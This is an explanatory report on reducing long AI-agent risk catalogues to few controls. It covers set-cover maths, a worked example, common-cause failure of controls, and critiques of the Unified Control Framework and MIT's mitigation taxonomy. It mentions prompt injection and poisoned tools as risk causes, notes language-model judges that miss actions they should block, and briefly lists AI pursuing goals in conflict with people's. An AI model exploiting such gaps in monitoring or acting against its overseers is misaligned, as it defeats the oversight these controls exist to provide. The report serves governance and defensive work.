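# Reducing a large catalogue of AI-agent risks to a small set of controls

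## What it means to reduce many agent risks to few controls

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools with limited human involvement. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a search engine, a customer database, an email account or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can send the email or make the payment itself. Companies, standards bodies and researchers have responded by writing risk catalogues, which are lists of separately described ways a system can cause harm. The longest have well over a thousand entries. An organisation cannot operate a thousand safeguards at once, so it chooses a much smaller number, often a few dozen, and treats them as covering the whole list.

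A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or the severity of a risk. Asking a manager to approve large payments makes a wrong payment less likely, and keeping a backup makes a wrong deletion less harmful. Controls that share a purpose or a mechanism form a control family, such as access restriction. Consolidation means merging many risks or measures into fewer groups so that a small set of controls addresses the risks. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

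*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that AI texts often use "hazard", "threat" and "risk" interchangeably, although a hazard in safety engineering is a condition that can lead to harm, and "threat" is a term from security. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, defines harm as an outcome that is bad for people or their interests, and risk as the size and likelihood of harm. A risk scenario is a single catalogue entry that states concretely what happens and to whom.

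### Why the catalogues grow

An agent works in a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Software called a harness keeps the loop going without waiting for a person. The agent's action space is everything it can reach while it runs, meaning its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

Entries in the catalogue multiply as the action space grows. Suppose an office agent reads four data sources and operates five tools. An attacker who hides an instruction in any of the sources could act through any of the tools, so this one kind of attack yields 20 risk scenarios. A sixth tool adds four more. Users also add entries, since one user may ask for another's data or trust an answer that nobody checked. In a multi-agent system, agents exchange messages, share data or delegate work to one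 another, and an error or a hostile message can travel between any pair. Three agents form three pairs, and ten form 45.

An agent's risk depends on what kind of tools it has as well as how many. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, lists five changes that amplify risk: from tools that only perceive to tools that act, from constrained to unconstrained environments, from low to high stakes, from narrow to wide-ranging use, and from tools written by people to tools written by AI systems. A faulty agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, but it cannot act on the world by itself.

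A catalogue's length comes partly from how it was compiled. For *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) prompted a language model to look for threats at every component, boundary and operating pattern of such systems. This produced about 1,700 candidates and eventually a catalogue of 193 threats. Duplication between lists adds more entries. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) reported that there are at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and that the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects entries from many of them, contains over 1,700 risks. They traced one risk, the leakage of personal data, to seven external frameworks that each describe it in their own terms, so a list combining those frameworks would include the same risk seven times.

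A catalogue can double in length because the agent gained new ways to do damage, or because the compilers described the old ways twice. Merging entries is harmless if they are duplicates, but may lose information if they describe different risks.

### Cause, event and impact

Many catalogues also mix causes, events and impacts. A cause is a weakness, control failure or outside trigger that leads to an event. An event is something observable that the agent does or fails to do. An impact is the consequence for the organisation or for other people. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) takes this distinction from operational risk management in finance and applies it to agents. In one of its examples, a customer exploits weak identity checks to request a large refund, and the agent pays it using access it legitimately holds. The weak checks are the cause, the fraudulent refund is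 the event, and the lost money is the impact.

Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent will read, appears on many lists as a risk, but Politano classes it as a cause. The risk to the firm is an unauthorised payment or a data leak, which can also have other causes.

The length of a risk list depends on what counts as an entry. An unauthorised payment, for example, is one event that could have three possible causes (an injected instruction, a stolen credential, a poisoned tool) and three impacts (lost money, a regulatory breach, harm to a customer). Listing the event, causes and impacts separately gives seven entries, while listing every path from cause to impact gives nine. Politano assigns each incident one primary event to avoid double counting, so a register that follows this rule has a single entry, with the causes and impacts recorded as fields.

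Galdon Clavell and colleagues find the same mixing across AI taxonomies generally, with "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" on one flat list. They object that an evaluator has to decide what to measure, how to detect it and what to recommend, and such a list doesn't show which entry serves which purpose. Counting missing controls as risks also inflates lists. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed inventory format for agents, includes missing approval and missing audit logging among its risk categories, next to credential misuse and memory leakage. Once "missing logging" is a risk, logging covers it by definition, so the control gets credit merely for existing.

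The separation matters for consolidation because controls act at different points in the chain. A filter that catches injected instructions addresses only one of the three causes above. A payment limit acts on the event itself, so it addresses all three paths. This is the main reason a short set of controls can address a long list of risks.

However, a weakness of the scheme is that Politano distinguishes unauthorised execution from autonomous policy violation by cause, specifically whether outside manipulation redirected the agent. An investigator who cannot establish why an agent misbehaved therefore cannot classify the event, and such cases will arise.

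### Two operations with one name

People use "consolidation" to mean either grouping risks or selecting controls. Grouping means putting similar risks together under a shared heading. Selecting means finding controls that each address many risks and keeping as few as are needed.

Grouping risks gives a catalogue fewer headings but does not tell an organisation what to do. Data leaks, stolen credentials and poisoned tools fit under "security", and mistaken deletions fit under "reliability", yet restricting the agent's access helps with all four. Two risks under the same heading, such as a biased decision and a loss of staff skill under "effects on people", may have no control in common. Controls can be grouped in the same way, so a published set of control families may only organise the controls, without claiming that they are enough to address the risks.

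A good grouping rule at least makes the choices repeatable. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split an entry when assessing it would need two different methods, and merge two entries when an auditor would always test them together. This rule gave them 70 subcategories in 10 categories. An auditor can use it to plan how much testing to do, but two risks that share a test may still need different controls.

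Most of the practical gains that proponents claim come from selection. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) propose 42 controls for 50 risk scenarios. They argue that using one set of controls for both risk management and legal compliance reduces duplicated work and governance costs, and lets a firm trace each control to the risks and rules behind it. Audits also become simpler, because an auditor can ask for the access logs once and use them as evidence for several risks. Politano's scheme provides accountability that a catalogue of a thousand entries without owners lacks. It assigns technical causes to engineering and security teams, and the events that deployed agents cause to the business lines that run them.

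### The mapping and the set-cover problem

Selecting controls starts with a risk-to-control mapping, a table of which controls its compilers believe reduce which risks. One control can reduce several risks, and a risk can have several controls. Coverage is the share of risks in the catalogue that a control set or framework offers a measure against, under a stated scoring rule.

*An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) used an existing mapping between 298 cybersecurity controls from a US government catalogue and 188 techniques that attackers use. Only 101 of the controls addressed any of the techniques, and 53 techniques had no control. A set of 20 controls addressed 134 techniques. Rahman and Williams note that the mapping does not show whether a control stops a technique fully or partly, or whether it is enough alone or works only with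 other controls.

With agents, a control may also cover a risk in one deployment but not in the next. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports on 35 participants who develop agent products. Some could not prepare a backup for every tool, and some had agents whose actions nobody could reverse, so a recovery control that worked in one product had no equivalent in another. Thirteen of the 35 struggled because mature controls did not yet exist.

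Once each control is mapped to the risks it answers, finding the smallest set of controls that together answer every risk is a standard computer science problem called set cover. *RandSet* (2026), a paper on software testing that uses the same mathematics, notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The number of possible combinations grows from 32 with five controls, which a person can check by hand, to about 10 to the power of 30 with a hundred.

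The usual shortcut is the greedy method. Pick the control that answers the most risks, strike those risks off, pick the control that answers the most of what is left, and continue until nothing is left. The resulting list can be longer than the best one by a factor of at most

H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 8 risks this factor is about 2.7, and for 193 it is about 5.8. These are worst cases, and the method often does much better. *RandSet* cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee an essentially better factor.

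An organisation that can afford only a fixed number of controls must instead cover as many risks as possible with them. For this problem, the greedy method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable coverage. *KEVGraph* (2026), a tool that plans software security fixes, distinguishes this guarantee from the one for full coverage and uses the greedy method to look for a set of fixes that removes every vulnerability. At each step, it chooses the fix that removes the most remaining vulnerabilities. It considers whether attackers are known to exploit them only to break ties.

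That ordering shows that plain set cover optimises a count of entries. A real choice must also account for budgets, the effectiveness of each control and the dependencies among controls, as *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025) argues, and for an attacker who can respond to the selection.

### Eight risks and five controls

A small invented example makes the difficulties visible. It has eight risks, which mix causes and events in the way that real catalogues do:

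- R1: injected instructions make the agent leak data.
- R2: the agent deletes something by mistake.
- R3: someone steals a credential that the agent uses.
- R4: the agent relies on a poisoned tool, one that an attacker has tampered with.
- R5: the agent takes an action that leaves no log.
- R6: one agent's error grows as other agents build on it.
- R7: staff lose the skill to check the agent's work.
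- R8: the agent makes a biased decision while staying within its authorised scope.

Loss of skill (R7) is a current concern in the literature, though it may seem unlike the other risks. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of the risks of workplace agents, mentions it in its title.

Five controls are available. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its current task needs. Monitoring means recording what agents do and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Human approval requires a person to approve consequential actions before the agent takes them. Supply-chain checks vet tools before the agent may use them, and staff training keeps people able to do the work and judge it. The last column gives each risk's expected loss, which is its likelihood multiplied by its severity, in arbitrary units.

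| Risk | Least privilege | Monitoring | Human approval | Supply-chain checks | Staff training | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Injected instructions leak data | yes | | yes | | | 5 |
| R2 Mistaken deletion | yes | | yes | | | 5 |
| R3 Stolen credential | yes | yes | | | | 5 |
| R4 Poisoned tool | yes | | | yes | | 5 |
| R5 Unlogged action | | yes | | | | 5 |
| R6 Error amplified between agents | | yes | | | | 5 |
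| R7 Staff lose the skill to check | | | | | yes | 20 |
| R8 Biased decision within scope | | | yes | | | 10 |

The greedy method picks least privilege first because it covers four risks. Monitoring comes next and adds R5 and R6. Together, the two controls cover six of the eight risks, or 75%, and no other pair covers more. A manager who reads that figure could reasonably think the job is mostly done.

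Measured by loss, human approval and staff training are the better pair. They cover only four entries, but those carry 40 of the 60 units, while the six entries covered by least privilege and monitoring carry 30. Both sums overstate the benefit of the controls because they treat a covered risk as a solved one. If least privilege and monitoring together halved the loss on each of their six entries, 45 of the original 60 units would remain.

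The two entries outside the cover are R7 and R8. R8 breaks no access rule, so restricting access does not address it. R7 builds up in people over months of not doing the work, so there is no single moment at which an alarm could catch it. Controls that act on an agent's individual actions will tend to miss both, however many an organisation adds.

Covering all eight entries takes four controls. Three are required because only monitoring covers R5 and R6, only staff training covers R7, and only human approval covers R8. These three leave only R4 uncovered, so the fourth control can be either least privilege or supply-chain checks.

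Under set cover, the two resulting lists are equally good because each has four controls and covers every risk, but they differ a good deal in how many controls cover each risk. If the organisation keeps least privilege and drops supply-chain checks, R1, R2 and R3 each have two controls, but R4 goes from two to one. If it keeps supply-chain checks and drops least privilege, each of the eight risks has only one control.

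Rahman and Williams propose measuring this by a control's redundancy, which is the average number of alternative controls for the risks it covers. With all five controls in place, least privilege scores 1, because each of its four risks has one alternative. Without supply-chain checks, it scores 0.75. Monitoring scores only a third even with all five controls, because no other control covers R5 or R6. A minimal cover is minimal because it removes such alternatives. An organisation could instead require two controls for every risk, but R5 to R8 have only one each here, so it would first have to devise new controls.

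### When controls fail together

Defence in depth means using several protections so that safety holds even if some fail. The credential theft in R3 has two controls, least privilege and monitoring. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in 10% of 10% of cases, which is 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the same figure in its illustration of defence in depth, then discusses correlated failures.

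Now suppose that both controls depend on one identity service, the system that establishes who is making a request. When it takes the thief for a senior administrator, least privilege grants an administrator's access, and monitoring sees an administrator at work and stays quiet. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several controls at once because they depend on the same thing. If the identity service causes half of each control's failures, then in 5% of cases it brings down both. To that one adds the small chance that they fail separately at the same moment:

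joint failure ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the failure rate of each control, and β, which reliability engineers call the beta factor, is the share of failures that come from the common cause. With p at 10% and β at one half, the joint failure rate is about 5%, five times the rate for independent controls. The second control still helps, but far less than one would expect from the table. Even a β of one tenth nearly doubles the joint failure rate, from 1% to 1.8%.

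Measurements on AI systems support the same conclusion. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two language-model judges each missed about 10% of the agent actions they should have blocked, and together missed about 5%. Developing programs separately doesn't eliminate shared failures either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five coding agents write 48 programs to the same specification and found that the programs had substantial failures in common.

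Shared dependencies also occur in ordinary infrastructure. In May 2025 Google added a feature to Service Control, the part of its cloud that checks requests against policies. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change lacked proper error handling. A policy update on 12 June triggered the fault, and the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes reports that Google's systems could then authorise no requests. Some customers ran their monitoring on the same cloud and lost that too, so they couldn't see what was happening, according to a copy of Google's incident report posted by the software company Ventrata. The access check failed by blocking requests, whereas the credential example assumes the more dangerous case, in which access is wrongly allowed. But access control and monitoring still failed for the same reason, and a mapping with a tick in each column would not have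 shown that they could.

### Four ways to justify a reduction

Anyone who reduces a long list of risks to a few controls needs reasons to believe that those controls still address the listed risks. Published reductions rely on four justifications, often several at once.

A shared cause is the most direct of these. R1 and R4 both begin with an attacker getting hostile material in front of the agent, so a measure that reliably kept such material out would deal with both. The argument depends on the claim about causes. Data can also leak because an employee misconfigured a database, and removing one cause doesn't stop the others from producing the same event.

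Risks with different causes can share a point of enforcement. R1 to R4 start in different ways, but in each of them the damage depends on what the agent's access allows, so a limit on that access applies to all four. An engineer can test this claim by checking whether every route to the damage passes through the point where the limit is enforced. The limit does not prevent harm within the agent's permissions, as in R8, and if enforcement fails at that point, it fails for all four risks.

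Agreement among experts is easier to obtain. Reviewers check whether the groups and the mapping make sense, and they can catch errors that no formula would detect. The value of their agreement depends on who they are and how independently they worked from the compilers and from each other, since people with the same training may well overlook the same risk.

Counted coverage, in which somebody scores each entry and reports a percentage, depends on the scoring rule, who wrote the entries and which entries are included, even though it looks the most objective. *AgentRiskBOM* makes 100% of its modelled risk categories visible, against 10.5% and 20.9% for two older kinds of inventory, but its own developers chose those categories. The 20 security controls that Rahman and Williams selected address 134 of 188 attack techniques, or 71%. If the count excludes the 53 techniques that no control in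 the catalogue addresses, the same 20 controls cover 134 of 135.

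## 42 controls for 50 risk scenarios in the Unified Control Framework

The Unified Control Framework is a library of controls for companies that build or use AI. Eisenberg and colleagues developed it at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. It covers all kinds of AI systems, and only a small part of it concerns agents.

The framework has three linked libraries. The first contains 50 risk scenarios in 15 types. The second contains policy requirements, which restate legal duties in simple language and cite the original text. The third contains 42 controls, each with a description, guidance on carrying it out, and links to the other two libraries. One control can address several risks or laws, and a single risk or law can require several controls. A company picks the risks and laws that apply to it and follows the links to a list of controls, which becomes its governance plan.

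### From three taxonomies to 50 scenarios

The risk scenarios come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Eisenberg and colleagues chose the risk types, extracted scenarios from these sources, looked for gaps and then merged duplicates. They found that academic lists covered harms to society well but often left out a company's dependence on its suppliers, while industry lists did roughly the opposite. None of the sources had a category for operational risks, so the Unified Control Framework adds one, with scenarios on integration, maintenance and scaling.

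The language model Claude did much of the merging. It grouped descriptions with similar meanings, and experts revised the groups. Claude also scored the descriptions for clarity, specificity and relevance to companies, and helped to draft new risks to fill gaps, which the experts checked. The paper attributes 38 of the 50 scenarios to existing taxonomies, but its appendix cites a source for only 36.

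Eisenberg and colleagues wanted categories that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility, so that a fairly simple procedure could decide which scenario applies and what a company should do about it. Credo AI also wanted to replace its previous risk library, which contained duplicates, mixed levels of abstraction, and was too large to use easily, according to the company's product documentation page *Risk Scenario & Control Library*.

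The finished list still has overlaps. If an injected instruction makes an agent email patients' medical records to a stranger, the incident fits "vulnerability to adversarial attacks", "compromised sensitive information" and "regulatory compliance". In Politano's terms these are a cause, an event and an impact, so a single incident will often match all three. Another scenario, "inadequate observability", describes missing logs, which are an absent control listed as a risk.

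Exhaustiveness is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of risks for comparison. *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free* (Eisenberg and Sanders, 2026) reports that the framework's successor at Credo AI had 80 scenarios in 16 categories by March 2026. Some of the increase from 50 may come from splitting old scenarios more finely.

The paper's table of risk types gives a total of 50 scenarios, although its rows add up to 51. The table counts four performance and robustness scenarios, but the appendix lists only three, so 50 is the correct total.

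The framework covers AI agents only lightly. Its "AI agency" type has three scenarios: the possible welfare and rights of AI systems, AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, and AI with dangerous capabilities such as weapons development. None of them describes an agent that deletes the wrong file, has more access than its task requires, or passes an error to another agent. A company could fit some of these failures under security or robustness.

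The controls have a similar gap, since none explicitly requires least privilege, which limits what an AI system can reach. The framework's access control limits which people and processes can reach the system. The closest control to least privilege is the one on human-AI interaction, which covers human overrides and limits on autonomous decisions. A company with agents would have to add tool permissions to that control or to the access control.

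### From over 100 controls to 42

Eisenberg and colleagues first wrote at least one control for each risk, which gave them more than 100. Many overlapped because documentation, testing and monitoring each help with several risks. The team merged them by judgement over several rounds, without solving a set-cover problem, until 41 remained. They added the 42nd after comparing these controls with a state law.

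The 41 controls address an average of 4.1 scenarios each, ranging from one to eight. That implies about 168 links between controls and scenarios, or 3.4 controls per scenario, so a typical risk has more than one control. But the sample entry for "lack of training data transparency" lists only one. The paper does not include the full mapping, so readers cannot count how many other risks depend on a single control.

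The three harmful-content scenarios (toxic, sexually abusive, and dangerous or violent material) share the same controls. Eisenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that one team could manage them together. The three would then differ only in how that team carries out the controls.

In interviews, six employees of an AI governance company assessed whether the Unified Control Framework's risk list was comprehensive, understandable and applicable. The same six and one more person reviewed the guidance for the controls, with one to three reviewers for each control. The paper acknowledges that its validation rested mainly on interviews with colleagues and that it did not systematically survey practitioners at other enterprises.

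Claude also checked the risk-to-control mapping for gaps, and Claude and GPT-4o drafted the guidance. Claude therefore helped to write the risks, score them and check their links to controls, while a small group of colleagues reviewed the results. Anything that Claude or this group tended to miss could go unnoticed at every stage.

Credo AI also has a commercial interest in the framework. It includes the library in its product, and the paper argues that governance software can speed up adoption of the framework. This makes outside review of the mapping more important, though it doesn't show that the mapping is wrong.

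### Tracing the documentation control

The control "Establish AI system documentation framework" shows how the three libraries fit together. It requires records of where the training data came from, how the system is built and how its components interact. Eisenberg and colleagues link it to risks including lack of training data transparency, opaque system architecture, and over- or under-reliance by users.

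The first two links are easy to defend, since an auditor can hardly examine a system that nobody has described. The link to over-reliance is weaker, because documentation changes how people use a system only if they read it and it explains the system's limits in terms they understand.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation. The Unified Control Framework links the same control to the Colorado AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. One well-kept set of records could therefore help meet three sets of rules and address several risks, which is the framework's intended benefit.

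However, the paper's Colorado table omits this control and maps the documentation duties to another one, a process for sharing documents with third parties. A company that followed the table literally would set up a way to send documents without any instruction to write them. The paper says each legal requirement should lead to the smallest set of controls sufficient to meet it, but the set for these duties appears to be missing a control.

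### How configuration adds to the work

The list of 42 controls is short partly because the controls are abstract. To use one, a company must choose a configuration, meaning the specific tasks the control requires for a particular system. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, maps to a general control on fairness testing. The law requires a calculation of disparate impact, which compares outcomes between groups, so that calculation becomes a task in the configuration. A hospital testing a diagnostic model under the same control would need different data and measures.

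The sample guidance for the control on access lists five actions, from writing a policy to scheduling regular reviews, and five kinds of evidence. If every control had five actions, a company adopting all 42 would have 210 actions to complete, not counting any work to adapt them to a particular system.

Some controls are much larger. "Establish AI Risk Management System" includes risk assessment, monitoring, governance structures and response procedures, which is close to an entire governance programme. Eisenberg and colleagues concede that keeping the list short sometimes meant putting a major undertaking into one control. They did this so that companies could use their existing processes. This makes sense for a bank with a large security department, but a small company may have no such processes.

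"The Unified Control Framework" leaves a precise method for choosing configurations to future work. In a later white paper, from 2026, Credo AI calls this task "Agent Governance Configuration" when it is done for agents. The term means governing an agent through the settings of its harness software.

The list of controls has grown again. Credo AI's *AI Governance Insights Hub*, a free online database, lists 116 controls for 80 risks, about 1.5 per risk, compared with 0.8 in the 2025 framework. That is more than the "over 100" controls on the initial list, before merging. The two counts may not be directly comparable, because splitting broad controls into narrower ones would raise the number without adding protection.

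Narrow controls are easier to audit. One entry in Credo AI's *Control Library*, another page of its product documentation, requires companies only to document abuse and misuse incidents. An auditor can check that quickly, whereas checking a "comprehensive documentation framework" first requires agreement on what it should contain. A company that wants concrete controls has to accept a longer list or work out the details later, when it configures the controls.

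### What a link in the mapping means

When Eisenberg and colleagues link a control to a risk, they assume only that the control reduces the risk by a "non-negligible" amount. The size of the reduction depends on the system and on how the company carries out the control.

Suppose a risk has an expected loss of 10 units and two linked controls, one that reduces the loss by 5% and another that reduces it by 80%. Used alone, the first leaves a residual risk of 9.5 units and the second leaves 2, but the mapping shows the same link for both. A company that can afford only one control cannot use the table to choose between them or to calculate the residual risk after adopting either.

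The number of scenarios linked to a control does not measure how much harm the control prevents. Adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make the system misbehave, is linked to eight scenarios, the most of any control in the library. Testing finds weaknesses, but the risk falls only when someone fixes them. A control linked to one scenario could prevent more harm if it stops a severe event.

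The paper describes this lack of measurement as a critical limitation and suggests using incident databases to estimate the effects of controls. *AI Governance Insights Hub* takes a simpler approach and lets users rate how well controls work, how difficult they are to implement, and how severe and likely the risks are. These ratings could identify controls that practitioners find useless, but they are opinions from people who chose to take part.

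Some controls can be tested experimentally. *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (2026) describes a test of a 150-control specification for language models, using 260 adversarial prompts across 30 risk domains and a panel of three judges. The study compares blocks of controls to find which ones reduce risk most, so that users can select a small set based on measured effects. This method suits controls that change a model's responses, but it would be much harder to apply to staff training or supplier assessment, where the effects may take months to appear.

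### The Colorado test

Eisenberg and colleagues checked the framework against something other than their own risk list by mapping it to the Colorado AI Act of 2024. They chose this law because it combined technical and organisational duties and applied to both developers and deployers, the companies that use AI systems. They derived twelve requirements from it and matched them to controls by hand.

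The control library did not cover one of the law's requirements, that deployers disclose any algorithmic discrimination they discover. Its incident controls dealt only with harmful content and privacy breaches. The Unified Control Framework therefore added a general incident-response control, which brought the total to 42. The paper's results section reports that 13 of 14 requirements matched, although the appendix lists only 12.

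This gap shows the limits of coverage as a measure. The library already had at least one control for every risk scenario, yet it had no general procedure for handling incidents. The rest of the exercise is modest evidence, because the twelve requirements use only ten of the 42 controls, the authors judged the matches themselves, and, as they note, compliance still lacks an independent assessment.

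The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026 (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. The table shows how the new law treats six of the old duties, based on summaries by Jones Walker and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

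| Duty in the 2024 law | Control in the framework | Position under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer runs a risk management programme | Performance testing, fairness testing and risk management system | Dropped |
| Deployer completes an impact assessment | Societal impact assessment | Dropped |
| Deployer discloses discrimination it discovers | General incident response | Dropped, including the 90-day report to the Attorney General |
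| Deployer notifies consumers about the system | Disclosure of AI use | Kept, as notice before use |
| Deployer offers an appeal | User rights and recourse | Changed to data correction and human review on request |
| Developer gives deployers documentation | Documentation sharing | Kept |

Colorado adopted final rules for the new law in November 2026, but it is uncertain when enforcement will start. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI has challenged the law in court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an injunction. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request. As of 27 November, it was not certain that xAI would seek the injunction.

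Eisenberg and colleagues argue that companies can invest in controls now without wasting the effort when regulations change. Colorado's repeal of its old law gives this claim some support. Incident response and impact assessment remain useful even when the law doesn't require them, and Jones Walker advises companies to keep the governance programmes they built for the old law. But deployers must now explain an adverse outcome to the consumer within 30 days, which adds tasks under the framework's controls on explanation and recourse. A company can therefore keep the same controls but needs to rewrite its configurations for Colorado.

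### Controls that nobody enforces

A company can choose the right control for a risk and still fail to operate it. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) objects that the Unified Control Framework's mapping of risks to controls cannot show whether the person responsible for a control exercises it, though he considers the framework the most operationally mature governance work he knows of.

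Shariff gives the example of a company whose regional commercial director must approve discounts above 10%. The director is new, and sales staff still take difficult cases to the previous one. Staff often get urgent approvals by phone or email and complete the official record afterwards. He argues that if the company sets an agent's permissions only from the roles recorded in its pricing software, the agent can comply with the written policy without following how the company actually makes these decisions.

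Shariff proposes a score for the gap between documented and actual authority. Investigators would compare decision logs with emails, analyse who communicates with whom, and interview staff. He has not yet tested the method.

Eisenberg and colleagues state that using the framework does not guarantee that a company meets its obligations, and that independent evaluation remains critical. In their documentation example, checking whether the company complied is a step outside the framework.

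That is a fair answer about scope, but consolidation makes the problem more serious. The average control addresses about four scenarios, so neglecting one can weaken protection against several risks. The framework calls for evidence such as policies and logs, which helps if the evidence reflects what happened, but in Shariff's example, a record completed after the event could look entirely in order.

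Credo AI now offers a product for part of this gap. *Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor* (Aldana, 2026) announces a research preview of software that governs agents through the harness. According to Credo AI's *Agent Governor* page, it turns written policies into controls that operate while the agent runs. Such software could stop an agent from exceeding a discount limit, but it would not reveal that the wrong manager was approving the exceptions.

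### Keeping each source's verdict

Merging entries can also erase where each one came from and how its source judged the risk. Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes a way to keep both. Its taxonomy combines the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in eight domains, such as human oversight and data governance. Each merged control is linked to the article, clause or guidance behind it and to the evidence that a company has carried it out.

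Dhiman also keeps a separate risk verdict for each source, because the three assess risk differently. The EU AI Act classifies many systems as high-risk because their intended use appears on a list. Users of the NIST framework measure risk in context, and ISO/IEC 42001 has organisations assess their own risks and keep improving how they manage them.

One of his examples is a clinical system that decides which scans a radiologist should review first. It is legally high-risk even if the hospital measures a low residual risk. If a risk register had room for only one score, the people filling it in would have to choose one of the two ratings or average them, and a hospital that saw only "low" might overlook its legal duties.

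Separate records would also prevent companies from mistaking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for compliance with the EU AI Act, which could happen if a merged control has a single tick for both. The certificate shows that an organisation runs a suitable management system, but it does not establish that a particular AI system complies with the Act.

The Unified Control Framework already keeps part of this trail. Its policy requirements cite the law, and most of its risk scenarios cite a source taxonomy, but those citations mean only that the source mentions something similar. For example, one NIST entry on supply chains and component integration informed several third-party scenarios, and the appendix does not show which parts of it each scenario is based on. With Dhiman's links, a reader could find the original entry and see which details were lost in merging. After the Colorado repeal, a company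 could also have used them to look up every control and piece of evidence tied to the old law.

These records would not measure how much a control reduces risk or show whether anyone enforces it. Dhiman describes the taxonomy as conceptual and has not yet tested it in the field. He also says that all three of his sources address agents only partially, so preserving their verdicts would not fill the gaps they share. Maintaining the links would also use up some of the time that merging saves.

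## 831 measures in four categories in the MIT mitigation taxonomy

The MIT AI Risk Repository's researchers have also catalogued 831 measures that organisations could take against AI risks. They drew the measures from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories and 23 subcategories. They published the first version in July 2025 as *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025). The newest version, a December preprint with the same title (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), has the same categories and counts.

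The team calls the taxonomy preliminary and plans to revise it after a systematic literature review, which is under way according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database*. In August 2026 the Initiative still listed the taxonomy as a draft and listed no successor.

The 13 documents date from 2023 to 2025. They include government guidance, a draft EU code of practice, a vetoed Californian bill, a survey of experts and the Unified Control Framework. The 831 measures are controls. Saeri and colleagues group them but do not select among them, so the taxonomy is an index rather than a short list for an organisation to adopt.

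| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

### Five ways to group the same measures

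The team tried five bases for grouping:

- the stage of risk management, such as identifying, assessing or reducing a risk
- the stage of the AI system's lifecycle, from design to use
- the actor who designs, carries out or enforces the measure, or whom it affects
- the risk that the measure addresses
- whether the measure acts on the technical system or on people's behaviour.

Three of the taxonomy's examples show how much the choice matters. Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model. Customer checks verify the identity of people who want access. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. A developer might use all three because it fears that a customer will build a biological weapon with the model's help.

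| Basis | Unlearning | Customer checks | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of risk management | Reduction | Reduction | Assessment |
| Lifecycle | Training | Use | Testing |
| Actor | Model developers | Sales or compliance staff | Internal or outside testers |
| Risk addressed | Weapons misuse | Weapons misuse | Weapons misuse |
| Technical or social | Technical | Social | Technical |
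| MIT subcategory | Model safety engineering | Access management | Testing and auditing |

Only grouping by risk puts all three measures together. The first basis groups unlearning with customer checks because both reduce the risk, while the technical or social basis groups it with the evaluations because both deal with the model itself.

Saeri and colleagues chose a combination of lifecycle and technical or social grouping, which accommodated the largest proportion of measures. They also tried to keep together measures that similar people would carry out in similar ways. This suits a manager dividing work among teams, but someone who wants every measure against weapons misuse has to search at least three subcategories.

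Combining two bases also puts similar actions in different subcategories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* gives some form of filtering as an example under model safety engineering, content safety and data governance, and background checks on staff under both conflicts of interest and infrastructure security. The purposes differ, but a company could run one background check and count it under both subcategories.

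Like the Unified Control Framework, the taxonomy has no obvious place for least privilege, because its access management subcategory covers only who may use an AI system and for what purposes. An organisation would probably have to file least privilege under model safety engineering, next to restrictions on a model's capabilities.

### The cost of fitting everything in

The MIT AI Risk Initiative wanted the taxonomy to be practical, to make sense to engineers, policymakers and executives, and to cover as many kinds of measure as possible. It acknowledges that this breadth made the taxonomy less coherent.

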